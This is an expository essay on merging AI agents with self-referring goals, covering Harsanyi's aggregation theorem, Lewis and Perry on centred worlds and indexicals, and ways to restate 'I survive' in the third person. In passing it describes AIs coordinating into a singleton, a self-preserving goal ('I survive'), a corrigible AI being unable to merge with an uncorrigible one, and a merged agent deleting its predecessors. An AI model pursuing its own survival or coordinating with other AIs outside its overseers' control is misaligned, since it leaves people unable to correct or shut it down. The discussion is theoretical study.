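# Merging agents whose goals refer to themselves or rest on different world models

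## What two goals must have in common before they can be merged

In decision theory, merging two agents means replacing them with one agent whose goal serves both. The new agent usually gets a weighted sum of the two old utility functions. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The new agent multiplies each of the two old numbers for an outcome by a fixed weight, adds the results, and works towards the highest total. Economists in the 1950s gave this sum its modern justification when they wanted to combine many people's preferences into one standard for a society. Writers on artificial intelligence adopted it because two programs, unlike two people, might literally merge by handing everything they own to a successor they designed together.

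Goals are easy to add in the stock examples, where one agent wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and each can count both. Other goals are harder to add. An agent may want to survive, or want its own copies to do well, and then what would satisfy the goal depends on who holds it. Two agents may describe the world in such different terms that neither can apply its goal to the other's description. An agent may also leave some options unranked without regarding them as equally good. Work on these cases draws on the philosophy of personal identity as much as on decision theory.

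### From trade to merger

In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to a mailing list on advanced AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the expense of getting managers and staff to act in the owners' interest. Dai argued that two AIs could get the benefits of a merger without the agency costs by building a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each would have to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an already running AI contains.

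Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could get the same result by all adopting one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. That process might stop at two blocs, since no third party would be left to enforce an agreement between them.

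The online rationality and AI forum LessWrong has an entry on this kind of deal, called a "values handshake", which uses an example from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*. A human-built AI that wants paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. War would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and both AIs can predict their odds of winning, say 60 to 40. So they rewrite themselves into a successor they have agreed on beforehand, which pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander argues that this is better than dividing the universe between them because some resources suit paperclips better and others suit thumbtacks, and the successor can use each resource for whichever it suits without any trading.

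A 60/40 mix could mean giving each goal that share of the universe or giving each goal that weight in a sum, and these can lead to different outcomes. If every resource served both goals equally well and each AI simply wanted as much of its product as possible, weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for the other product would yield only paperclips. This is one reason an agent may refuse a weighted sum.

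Dai returned to the idea in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that an AI built to let humans shut it down or change it could seemingly not merge with one that lacked this feature. A 2023 reply, *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, objects that future AIs may have no explicit utility functions, in which case talk of merging those functions makes little more sense than it does for humans. This is a fair worry about whether mergers will happen. It is a weaker objection to the theory, which requires orderly preferences but not a utility function written in code.

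### Lotteries and utility numbers

Here, an outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in as much detail as either agent's goal needs. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. Agents are seldom sure what their actions will lead to, so when they choose an action they are usually choosing a lottery rather than a single outcome.

Lotteries also let us measure how much an agent likes something. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give an example in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Someone likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. We assign a utility of 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s at which this person is indifferent between getting a strawberry for certain and a lottery that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If s is 0.5, the strawberry is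 halfway up the scale, and a smaller s puts it closer to the coconut.

Numbers found in this way have a useful property: the utility of a lottery equals its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each counted in proportion to its probability. For a lottery p that gives outcomes x₁ to xₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

U(p) = p₁·U(x₁) + … + pₖ·U(xₖ).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences meet a few axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a version with four. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity requires that an agent that likes lottery p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, also likes p at least as much as r. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two options doesn't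 change which is better. Continuity rules out options so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else. Economists call preferences that meet these axioms von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences.

The axioms don't fix the zero point or unit of a utility scale, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If U describes an agent, so does a·U + b for any positive a and any b. A weight of 2 on an agent's utility therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scales, and setting scales and weights is a separate task.

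### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose two agents have 100 units of computing power to divide. A wants to survive, and B wants its copies to prosper. There are three possible outcomes: A gets all 100 units, B's copies get all 100, or each side gets 50. Each agent scores its best outcome 1 and its worst 0. A values the even split as much as an 80 per cent chance of getting everything (and otherwise nothing), and for B the figure is 60 per cent. A merged agent that weights the two equally then has these scores.

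| Outcome | U_A | U_B | ½·U_A + ½·U_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 100 units | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B's copies get 100 units | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 units each | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The merged agent picks the even split. It would keep picking it unless A's weight were more than three times B's or B's were more than twice A's.

So far the sum is only one rule among many. The merged agent could instead multiply the two scores, or attend to whichever is lower. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the argument for adding. His theorem has three premises, which for two agents come to this. A and B both have von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences over the lotteries on some set of outcomes, X. The merged agent has such preferences too, over the same lotteries. And the merged agent respects unanimity: where A and B are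 both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent, and where one of them prefers the first lottery and the other does not object, the merged agent prefers it as well. It follows that there are positive weights w_A and w_B and a constant b such that, for every outcome x in X,

W(x) = w_A·U_A(x) + w_B·U_B(x) + b,

where W is the merged agent's utility function. The constant makes no difference to any choice.

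Adding a fourth outcome to the example, in which a fight destroys the machines and both agents score 0, shows why. The merged agent's score for destruction can also be set to 0, with w_A as its score when A gets everything and w_B as its score when B's copies do. One lottery gives an even chance of the 50-50 split and of destruction. Another gives everything to A with probability 0.4, everything to B's copies with probability 0.3, and otherwise ends in destruction. A expects 0.4 from either lottery and B expects 0.3 from either, so both are indifferent, and by unanimity the merged agent must be indifferent too. Half its score for the split therefore equals 0.4·w_A + 0.3·w_B, so its full score for the split is 0.8·w_A + 0.6·w_B. This is the sum of A's score for the split, 0.8, weighted by w_A, and B's, 0.6, weighted by w_B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the general two-person case the same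 way, and they trace the additive form to the laws of probability, which already make the expected score of every lottery a weighted sum.

Someone may still want the merged agent to value evenness for its own sake. If it has equal weights but adds a bonus of 0.1 for the even split, that split scores 0.8 instead of 0.7. If the second lottery then improves slightly, to a 0.42 chance of everything for A and a 0.32 chance of everything for B's copies, both agents prefer it. But the merged agent scores it at 0.37 and the other lottery at 0.4, so it chooses the one both agents like less. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post about an AI meant to serve all of humanity, uses this kind of argument against adding a term for equality. The post also states the premise that the set of agents and their preferences must stay fixed, because otherwise agents gain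 by creating, destroying or altering one another. B makes copies, so this premise could fail here, but it holds if only A and B count as parties, with the preferences they have when they merge.

What we can conclude about the weights depends on how much unanimity we assume. Pivato sets out the variants in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the merged agent only has to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever A and B both are, the weights can have any sign, and Harsanyi remarked that excluding negative ones takes a further postulate. If it must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever both agents do, the weights cannot be negative. The full condition makes them positive. They are unique, up to a common factor, if for each agent there is some pair of lotteries between which only that agent has a preference. A and B meet this condition,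 since B does not care whether the machines go to A or to nobody. These conditions do not determine which positive weights to choose.

The best-known objection to the theorem is that its utilities need not measure welfare or strength of desire. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) reviews the long dispute between Harsanyi and the economist Amartya Sen on this point. The utilities are inferred from an agent's preferences among lotteries, and other numbers can represent the same preferences. For example, cubing the number assigned to each lottery preserves the ranking, although a lottery's number is then no longer the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. The objection is serious for Harsanyi, who wanted to defend utilitarianism, but much less serious for a merger, because A and B need the numbers only to predict which gambles each would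 take.

When two AIs have different beliefs, merging them also requires a way to combine those beliefs. In a closing note to his 2008 message, Dai proposed that the merged AI should average the two AIs' priors, the probabilities they start from, along with their utilities. Less than two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he described a case where this goes wrong. Two AIs find a locked safe whose contents each values at 3 units. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each values at 2 units. Each is 90 per cent sure of its own guess at the combination, and the guesses differ. If they stay separate, each tries its guess, because it expects 2.7 units in return for 2. A merged AI with averaged priors gives each guess a 45 per cent chance and expects only 1.35 units from trying it, so it leaves the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore refuse the merger.

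This problem is general, as an impossibility theorem presented by Mongin and Pivato shows. The theorem concerns two people who have different utility functions but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options. If a group preference respects unanimity and satisfies the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, the two people must have identical probabilities. The group's expected utility has one product of a probability and a utility for each state of the world, while the weighted sum has two, and these cannot be combined into one when both the probabilities and the utilities differ. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), on two parties who jointly build a machine, therefore replaces the fixed weighted sum with a different rule for parties whose beliefs differ. Disagreement about facts would complicate every case below without affecting what the goals refer to, so from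 here on A and B assign the same probability to every event.

### Three preconditions

Even with shared beliefs, the formula for W requires U_A and U_B to be defined over the same outcomes, because the theorem uses a single set X and a single set of lotteries over it. Suppose that A describes the world as processes running on particular machines, while B describes it as a family tree of programs and has no concept of hardware. Then U_A has a value for the outcome "process 7 runs on machine 3" but U_B does not, so the sum is undefined.

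The score a goal gives an outcome must also depend only on the outcome, not on which agent is evaluating it. Suppose the goal is "I survive" and only A keeps running. That outcome scores 1 if A is evaluating it and 0 if B is, so U_A(x) has no value until we specify who "I" is. Philosophers do this with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with an individual marked in them, but the x in Harsanyi's formula is an outcome with no individual marked.

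Each agent must also be able to rank every pair of outcomes, counting ties. Harsanyi, who took his axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak, noted that without a complete ordering there is not even an ordinal utility function, which only puts outcomes in order. Suppose B has no ranking between ten slow copies and one fast copy, and still has none after someone adds a little computing power to either option. This shows that B does not regard them as equal. A utility function would assign a number to each option, and two numbers are either equal or one is greater. No single function U_B can therefore represent B's preferences, so the sum used to merge the goals has no term for B.

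The table for A and B depended on all of this. It described the outcomes in the third person, with names, and A's 0.8 had already been interpreted as a score for A's survival. If the merged agent instead inherits the goals "I survive" and "my copies prosper" word for word, both refer to the merged agent. It could then delete A and B, give all 100 units to itself and its copies, and count both goals as fully achieved.

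## Testing whether a goal depends on who holds it

The merged agent could delete A and B because "I" and "my" referred to something different once it took over the goals. Searching for pronouns would miss goals that depend on who holds them but contain no pronoun. A goal can also be about its holder's fate without depending on who holds it. A reliable test therefore has to be based on the scores a goal gives rather than on its wording.

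### Worlds with a mark in them

A possible world is a complete way things could be, so it can serve as an outcome. It includes every fact that can be stated in the third person, such as which agents exist, what their names are and what happens to each. A centred world, written (w, i), is a world w with a marked individual i. Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, compares a possible world to a map, and a centred world to the same map with an arrow labelled "you are here".

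The idea goes back to an example from W. V. Quine, which Lewis retells in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). A cat chased by a dog wants to get onto a roof. Some possible world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and one in a dog's jaws, so the cat seems to both want and fear that world. Marking one of the cats removes the contradiction, and a world with such a mark is called a centred world. The cat wants the centred world in which the cat on the roof is marked, and fears the one in which the cat in the dog's jaws is marked. Quine put the mark on a point in space and time. Lewis suggested marking an inhabitant instead, in case two inhabitants occupy the same place at once. Two programs on one machine more or less do this.

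If a goal contains "now", the mark must also include a time. Lewis looks forward to the evening when he can be glad that the year's graduate admissions are over. He lives in the same world before and after that evening, with admissions on the same dates, but he has what he wanted only afterwards.

A utility function over centred worlds, u(w, i), assigns a number to each pair. Lewis asked how much of decision theory would have to change to allow this, and his answer was "very little". If an action gives the centred worlds probabilities P(w, i), its expected utility is still a probability-weighted average:

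EU = Σ P(w, i)·u(w, i).

Goals that concern only the world also fit this form, with the same number for every i, although Liao mentions an objection that selfless desires do not fit it. An agent acting alone can therefore have an indexical goal and still choose consistently. Merging agents with such goals is harder because Harsanyi's formula does not take i as an input.

### The swap test

To find out whether i matters, hold the world fixed, move the mark from one individual to another, and see whether the score changes. If

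u(w, i) = u(w, j)

for every world w and every two individuals i and j in it, the goal does not depend on who holds it, and we can write its score as U(w). One pair of unequal scores is enough to show that it does depend on the holder. The reasoning is Lewis's. He treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and a whole world is either in the set or outside it. So no proposition can stand in for a property that some inhabitants of a world have and others lack.

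The test uses a world in which A is running on 50 units of computing power and has never copied itself. B has shut down, but three copies of B are doing well on the other 50 units. A factory has filled a warehouse with paperclips. A goal scores 1 if this world satisfies it and 0 if not.

| Goal | Score with A marked | Score with B marked | Depends on the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I survive" | 1 | 0 | Yes |
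| "Agent A survives" | 1 | 1 | No |
| "My copies prosper" | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| "There are many paperclips" | 1 | 1 | No |

The test moves the mark but keeps the goal fixed, so B's actual goals don't affect the result. B may be indifferent to A's survival. The 1 in the second row means that this world would satisfy the goal "agent A survives" if B held it.

Equal scores in a single world don't show that a goal is independent of its holder. If A and B both keep running, "I survive" scores 1 whichever of them we mark. The scores differ only in worlds where one survives and the other doesn't. The two "No" entries hold in every world because neither goal mentions its holder, so moving the mark can't change the score.

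### Why names do not replace the mark

Lewis argues that even a full description of the world, with everyone's name in it, would not make the mark unnecessary, because "I" is not just short for a name. He imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis considers an opponent who believes in a second world, exactly like this one except that the gods have traded places. He replies that even if a god knew which of these two worlds was his, it would still contain two mountains on which he might be living.

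He then extends the story to desire. Both gods think their world very good and want it to be exactly as it is, but neither much cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but not for any further fact about the world. In the notation above, fixing U(w) for every world does not determine u(w, i).

Lewis also gives a less strange example than the all-knowing gods, and in this one someone must act. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, works out that he is one of two men in this position. The one in the Stanford library gets out by going downstairs, and the one in the Widener library gets out by going up. Suppose that both go down. The outcome is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener. Lewis remarks that these two cases are in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart.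 A program running as several copies could easily be in Lingens's position.

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) opens with an example of how belief is linked to action. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he realised that he was that shopper. Saying that he came to believe John Perry was making a mess doesn't explain why he stopped, unless we add that he believed he was John Perry, and that brings the first person back in. Perry also imagines seeing himself in a mirror and taking the reflection for someone else. He correctly believes that the man in the mirror, who is in fact John Perry, is making a mess, but he speeds up to catch him.

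Perry concludes that we must distinguish the state a believer is in from what they believe by being in it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and we can expect all of them to look in their own carts. But each shopper's belief is about a different person. The same distinction applies to goals. If A and B both have the goal "I survive", they are in the same state, but A's goal is about A and B's goal is about B.

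### Same wording, different goals

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Stated that way, their beliefs are identical even though their preferences differ. Replacing "my country" with each country's name makes the disagreement visible, but the nationalists are then no longer identical. Armstrong studies how copies of one agent should act when they can't tell which copy they are. If the agent is devoted to a cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips, all its copies rank outcomes the same way. If it is selfish, each copy has the motto "everything to me!" and tries to get the gain for itself.

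In the swap test, A and B should try the mark on the merged agent as well as on each other before they merge. Suppose both nationalists live in the same country. The goal then gives them equal scores in every world where this remains true, so swapping one for the other doesn't reveal that the goal depends on who holds it. But if they pass the goal on, word for word, to a successor that lives abroad, "my country" will refer to the successor's country.

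The dependence can be harder to see in software. Suppose two copies of a program share an environment and each has the goal "gain resources". Their source code is identical and may contain nothing that looks like a pronoun, but it makes each copy maximise the resources that this copy controls. If 100 units are available, copy 1 works towards the world in which copy 1 has all 100, and copy 2 works towards the world in which copy 2 has them. The two copies rank outcomes differently, so they have different utility functions. A reward learner, a program that learns to behave in whatever way increases a numerical signal it receives, is an even simpler example. Two identical reward learners on separate machines work to raise two different signals, so a world where the signal is high on one machine and low on the other scores high for one learner and low for the other.

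*Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry 2022) helps explain how a goal can depend on its holder without containing a word for the holder. When Perry sees a mug of beer in front of him, he can reach out and drink without any inner word for himself. The movement benefits whoever makes it. Perry calls this design efficient because one pattern serves many individuals: "We all scratch our different backs in the same way". Copied code can be efficient in the same sense.

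Comparing source code is therefore not enough for two AIs to establish that they want the same outcomes. This complicates Dai's proposal that each AI check the successor's code while they build it. An AI that finds an exact copy of its own goal in that code should be reassured only if the goal passes the swap test.

### Would scepticism about the first person remove the problem?

Some philosophers think that Lewis and Perry made too much of their examples. Stokke separates two claims inspired by the examples. The first is that first-person thoughts are necessary for intentional action, and the second is that they force us to revise the standard account of attitudes such as belief and desire. In *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), Magidor rejects the second claim, and in particular Lewis's move from possible worlds to centred ones. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also reject it in their book *The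 Inessential Indexical* (2013), and deny that first-person attitudes are essential to agency.

The sceptics argue that the puzzles have nothing special to do with "I". Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, illustrates this with a madman called Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Lewis had argued that a set of possible worlds cannot capture this belief, since there is no possible world in which Heimson is Hume. But Heimson's wife might also believe that Heimson is Hume, and her belief raises the same difficulty without being about herself. According to Morgan (2023), the sceptics suggest that Perry's supermarket case also illustrates a general point about explaining action, which is that we cannot freely exchange two terms for the same thing, whether or not one of them is "I". Ruth Millikan, according to *Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, holds that a person's inner "I"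 is a name like any other, except for its special connection to that person's abilities to act.

Even if the sceptics are right, we must know who holds the goal "I survive" before we can write down its content. On their account, the content of A's goal is that A survives, and the content of B's is that B survives. Both goals give scores to worlds, so the weighted sum is defined. But someone who finds "I survive" in a program's code must still find out which agent is running the program. If it is the merged agent, then on the sceptics' account the goal is that the merged agent survives.

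The dependence also appears in Cappelen and Dever's account of perception, which Miguel Ángel Sebastián discusses in the same journal issue as Perry's 2022 article. John and Berit are in different places, and each hears the same kind of sound coming from the left. Cappelen and Dever can explain the similarity without giving the two experiences a common content, by saying that John and Berit are each an x who hears the sound coming from x's left. This avoids a special first-person content, but x has the same role as i in u(w, i).

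Ninan, who thinks the sceptics can be answered, argues that the problem arises because philosophers have used the content of an attitude both to help explain what a person does and to help determine whether two people agree. With first-person attitudes, he argues, no single thing can do both. If A and B each have the goal "I survive", they behave alike, each guarding its own machine, which is a reason to say that they want the same thing. But they disagree about which of them should get the last working machine. A merger has to weigh that disagreement, so it needs to score the same outcome differently under A's goal than under B's.

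The dispute may still affect what an agent loses when it restates its goal. If the sceptics are right, "agent A survives" can express everything A wanted. If Lewis is right, A may also have a wish like the god's wish to be on the tallest mountain, which no ranking of worlds can express. A could then have a reason to refuse even a merger that guaranteed A's survival under its own name.

### Indexical goals and self-regarding goals

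If agent A has the goal "agent A survives", that goal is self-regarding because it is about A's own fate. It is not indexical, since it passes the swap test. B could have the same goal, with the same score for every world, and we would call B devoted to A rather than selfish. "My country right or wrong" is indexical but not self-regarding, because it concerns a country rather than the fate of the person who believes in it. "I survive" is both indexical and self-regarding, and "there are many paperclips" is neither. "My copies prosper" is indexical, but whether it is self-regarding depends on whether an agent's copies count as that agent.

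A self-regarding goal can go into a weighted sum as long as it is not indexical. If the merged agent inherits "agent A survives" instead of "I survive", it cannot satisfy the goal by deleting A and surviving itself. With enough weight on that goal, it will keep A running. This assumes that "agent A" refers to one definite thing, which is no longer obvious once A has copied itself.

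## Replacing "I" with a name, a description or a pointer

To restate an indexical goal in the third person, A needs a rule that fixes which individual "I" stands for in each possible world. Call the rule c_A, and let c_A(w) be the individual it picks out in world w. A then scores each world by putting the mark on that individual:

U_A(w) = u(w, c_A(w)).

The function u on the right is A's old goal, which takes a world and a marked individual as inputs. The rule supplies the individual, so U_A takes only a world. U_A therefore passes the swap test, and A can combine it with B's function in a weighted sum.

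Suppose A's goal is "I survive" and its rule is "the process with serial number 7". If process 7 keeps running and B's process, number 12, shuts down, U_A is 1. If process 12 keeps running and process 7 shuts down, U_A is 0. These scores stay the same whatever serial number the merged agent has. B restates its goal with a rule of its own, c_B.

The only remaining difficulty is choosing c_A. Two rules can pick out the same agent in the actual world but different agents in other possible worlds. Today "process 7" and "the process on machine 3" may both pick out A. If the merged agent later moves A to machine 5 and puts B on machine 3, the first rule still picks out A, but the second picks out B, so A's part of the goal then depends on what happens to B.

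### Names and serial numbers

Many philosophers think a name refers to the same individual in every possible world where that individual exists, whatever the individual is like there. If the merged goal used A's name in this way, A could change its hardware, its memories and even its label, and the goal would still refer to A.

But a name doesn't help anyone recognise its bearer. One account of centred worlds that Liao considers gives every possible individual a trivial "identity" property that belongs to it alone. These properties always distinguish individuals, but Liao grants that they don't explain what makes them distinct. That may be acceptable when a philosopher is describing the content of a thought, but it is a more serious gap for A, because the merged agent will have to examine an actual process and decide whether it is A.

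The merged agent can change a serial number as well as read it. It could write "7" on a trivial program that takes almost no compute to run, then shut A down, and U_A would still be 1. If the number is stored in A's memory, anyone who copies that memory also copies the number. A can block this relabeling by tying its goal to the process that had number 7 at the time of the merger, but then the number is part of a pointer that identifies the process by its history.

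Replacing "I" with a name also fails for wishes about who one is. In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) imagines two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in wards that look exactly alike. Each knows who is in which ward, but not whether he himself is D or E. D faces hours of painful surgery, while E will probably recover smoothly, so each hopes that he is not D. If we replace "I" with a name, D's hope becomes the hope that D is not D, which no world satisfies, and E's becomes the hope that E is not D, which every world satisfies. Either way, all worlds get the same score, so the restated goal can't favour one action over another.

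The patients care about the surgery, and "I avoid the surgery" can be restated better. "D avoids the surgery" is true in some worlds and false in others, and a surgeon could act on it. But D doesn't know that he should write down this sentence. An agent running as one of several identical processes may have the same problem, because it has to find out which name is its own before it can replace "I" with a name.

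### Descriptions

A could instead describe itself, for example as "a process that runs program P and whose log begins with these thousand entries". The merged agent could inspect any candidate, on any machine and at any time, to check whether it fits this description.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent. In one, the designers give the agent a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a sufficiently detailed description of the agent when they create it. In another, the utility function depends on the agent's perceptions. In the third, the agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about those who haven't made the same observation. Dai argues that an AI of this third kind would choose to rewrite itself to have a fixed copy of its current values, so it would have a reason to restate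 its goal even if it never merged with anyone. He adds that humans can't have started with the fixed design, since we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains.

Deciding how much detail to include is hard. Liao gives a method for constructing a counterexample to any incomplete list of features: imagine two individuals who match on everything in the list but differ on something it omits. Only an exhaustive list avoids such counterexamples. Liao uses the method to test accounts of how to mark an individual within one world, but A's rule has to work across many worlds, where an exhaustive list is useless. The list would include the exact contents of A's memory, so A would stop fitting the description as soon as it stored anything new. A looser description that allows for a year of new memories would also fit the copies A makes during that year.

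At the moment of copying, a perfect copy has the same code and memory as A, so no description of these, however long, can distinguish the two. To distinguish A from the copy, the rule has to mention something outside the code and memory, such as where and when A began.

### Pointers

A pointer identifies an individual by position or causal history, as in "the process that started on machine 3 at 09:00 on 1 March". It can distinguish A from a perfect copy, because the copy started later or somewhere else. It is also short, and A can write it without knowing much about its own contents.

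A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* compares pointing at oneself to a file offset, a number that locates data by their distance from the start of a file. The number still leads to the same data if we move the whole computer, but it leads to different data if we move only the number to a computer with different files. "The process running on this machine" has the same weakness, because once the merged agent holds that goal, "this machine" refers to the merged agent's machine. A must therefore specify the machine and the time in terms that mean the same to every reader.

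Position may still not be unique. Liao imagines a conscious ghost in exactly the same place as Perry while Perry spills sugar in the supermarket. They share coordinates, but only Perry is making a mess. Two processes that start on one machine in the same clock tick would create the same problem. A name and a time together can also fail. In another of Liao's cases, an older Perry travels back to the moment of the spill, so "Perry, at that moment" fits two people. An operator could create a similar ambiguity for A by restoring last week's backup while A is still running.

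Pointers also depend on details of history that A may not care about. If a power cut had delayed A until 09:05 and B had taken its slot, the rule above would pick out B. This matters less for a merger, because all the outcomes the merged agent can bring about come after the merger and share one past. If A did start on machine 3 at 09:00, a pointer to that event leads to A in every one of them. An agent that already exists and has good records of its origin therefore has reason to prefer this kind of rule. The agent still has to specify which later processes continue the one that started there, which depends on its criteria of survival.

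Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, makes position part of the evidence about what something wants. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each have one of a finite number of states, with a law that turns each state of the whole into the next. The basic description mentions only cells, so he has to define what an agent is and what it wants. He starts with structures. A structure is a finite set of particular cells together with their contents, so the same pattern in other cells is a different structure. A goal is a utility function u over entire histories of the automaton. To measure how far a structure str that exists at time step i has the goal u, Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem:

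P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u)·P(u) / P(str@i).

Here P(u) is the plausibility of the goal u before we look at the structure, and it is higher for simpler goals. P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent trying to maximise u would choose that structure at that step. The structure's welfare is the average of u over all possible goals, weighted by P(u | str@i).

Oesterheld explains in a footnote why the data must include the time step as well as the cells, which give the structure's location. Suppose the same pattern fills the same cells at step 5 and again at step 50. Without the step numbers, both occurrences would have the same utility function. Because that function applies to the whole history, the early pattern couldn't have a preference about its own fate without having the same preference about the later pattern's. With the step numbers, each occurrence can favour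 histories that go well for it after its own step. Both goals are still functions of the history alone, so they can be added together.

Oesterheld considers an alternative in which identical structures share a function, but each applies it only to the history from its own time onwards. This resembles keeping "now" in the goal. He objects that the alternative neglects cases where the past depends on a present action, such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already filled a box based on a prediction of what you will choose.

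Adding the time step allows identical patterns to have different goals but doesn't guarantee that they will. A goal that mentions particular cells and steps takes more symbols to write than a general one, so it starts with a lower probability. Oesterheld also intends P(u) to discount goals tailored to the structure that fulfils them. A self-regarding goal therefore ends up more probable than a general one only if the structure serves it much better than other structures would. As he acknowledges, nobody can compute the formula, so we can't check how often that happens. A and B have an easier task because they already know what they want and only have to write the position into the restated goal.

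### When nothing fits the rule

If c_A(w) picks out nothing, u(w, c_A(w)) has no value. Nolan argues that this gap is a defect in Lewis's theory of desire. Lewis claimed that a property can serve as the object of an attitude wherever a proposition can. On this view, to want warm weather is to want to be an individual in a world where it is warm.

Nolan replies that we also have desires about worlds that don't contain us. Someone may wish never to have existed, but no set of centred worlds captures that wish, because no possible individual lives in a world from which that individual is absent. Centred worlds can capture a wish to stop existing, because a world in which someone lives and then dies contains that person, so we can mark them as its centre. Nolan would also much rather his parents stayed together and were happy without ever having children than that kidnappers tortured them to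 death six months before his conception, though he exists in neither world. If Lewis were right, wanting there to be no avoidable suffering would amount to wanting not to be in a world that contains it, which Nolan calls "cosmic squeamishness".

So two agents can agree about every world in which they exist and still disagree about the rest. A has to decide how to value those other worlds when it restates "I survive" in the third person, because at least two third-person goals match its old one.

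| World | "A survives" | "A is never destroyed" |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps running | 1 | 1 |
| A runs, then stops for good | 0 | 0 |
| A never exists | 0 | 1 |

The old goal, u(w, i), determines the values in the first two rows, but it gives no value for the third because that world has no A to mark.

Nolan considers a defender of Lewis who says that this makes no difference to decisions, because anyone making a decision already knows that they exist. He replies that preferences about other worlds affect what people regret and sometimes what they choose. His character Sadsack, who wants most of all not to exist, is more likely than the average person to pay a charlatan who offers to erase him from the past. The defender's argument is stronger when two running agents merge, because nothing the merged agent does can make it false that A once ran.

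That reply works only if the rule can refer to A's past. Suppose A's rule is "the process on machine 3 at the end of the day", and the goal gives each day a score. Once A stops and the machine is empty, the rule picks out nothing on any later day. If A had given such days a score of 1 because nothing bad happens to it then, the merged agent could get the top score by shutting A down.

If A gives no score to worlds where it is absent, any action that might lead to such a world has an undefined expected utility. Scoring those worlds 0 makes their ranking depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose A scores running with 100 units of computing power as 1, running with 50 units as 0.8, and being shut down as 0. Subtracting 2 from each score gives −1, −1.2 and −2, which represent the same preferences. A world scored 0 because A is absent ties with being shut down on the first scale but ranks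 above all three outcomes on the second.

This effect appears in research on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments and maximises expected reward. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the missing probability as the chance of death, and shows that for a reward maximiser this is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 from then on. An agent therefore gets more reward by dying if all the rewards available in life are negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the suicidal behaviour of agents with negative rewards among the consequences researchers have studied.

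A can avoid an arbitrary default by using lotteries, as it did for its other scores. Suppose A is indifferent between never having existed and a lottery that gives it 100 units with probability 0.1 and otherwise shuts it down. Its absence then scores 0.1 on the first scale and −1.9 on the second, and has the same place in the ranking on both. If A also cares about paperclips, one number won't be enough, because some worlds without A contain more paperclips than others. The full restatement therefore needs a second function, v_A, for worlds in which the rule picks out nothing:

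U_A(w) = u(w, c_A(w)) if c_A picks out something in w, and v_A(w) if it doesn't.

Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, shows how to fill some of these gaps from the wording of a goal. He starts with a sentence containing a blank, such as "x does not exist", and a function that maps each individual to the proposition we get by filling the blank with that individual. For Sadsack, this is the proposition that Sadsack does not exist. Turner then uses the philosopher Kit Fine's distinction between truth in a world and truth at a world. A proposition must exist in a world to be true in it, but it can be true at a world, as judged from outside, without existing there. "Sadsack does not exist" is true at every world without Sadsack, so those worlds satisfy his desire even though he isn't in them to have any properties.

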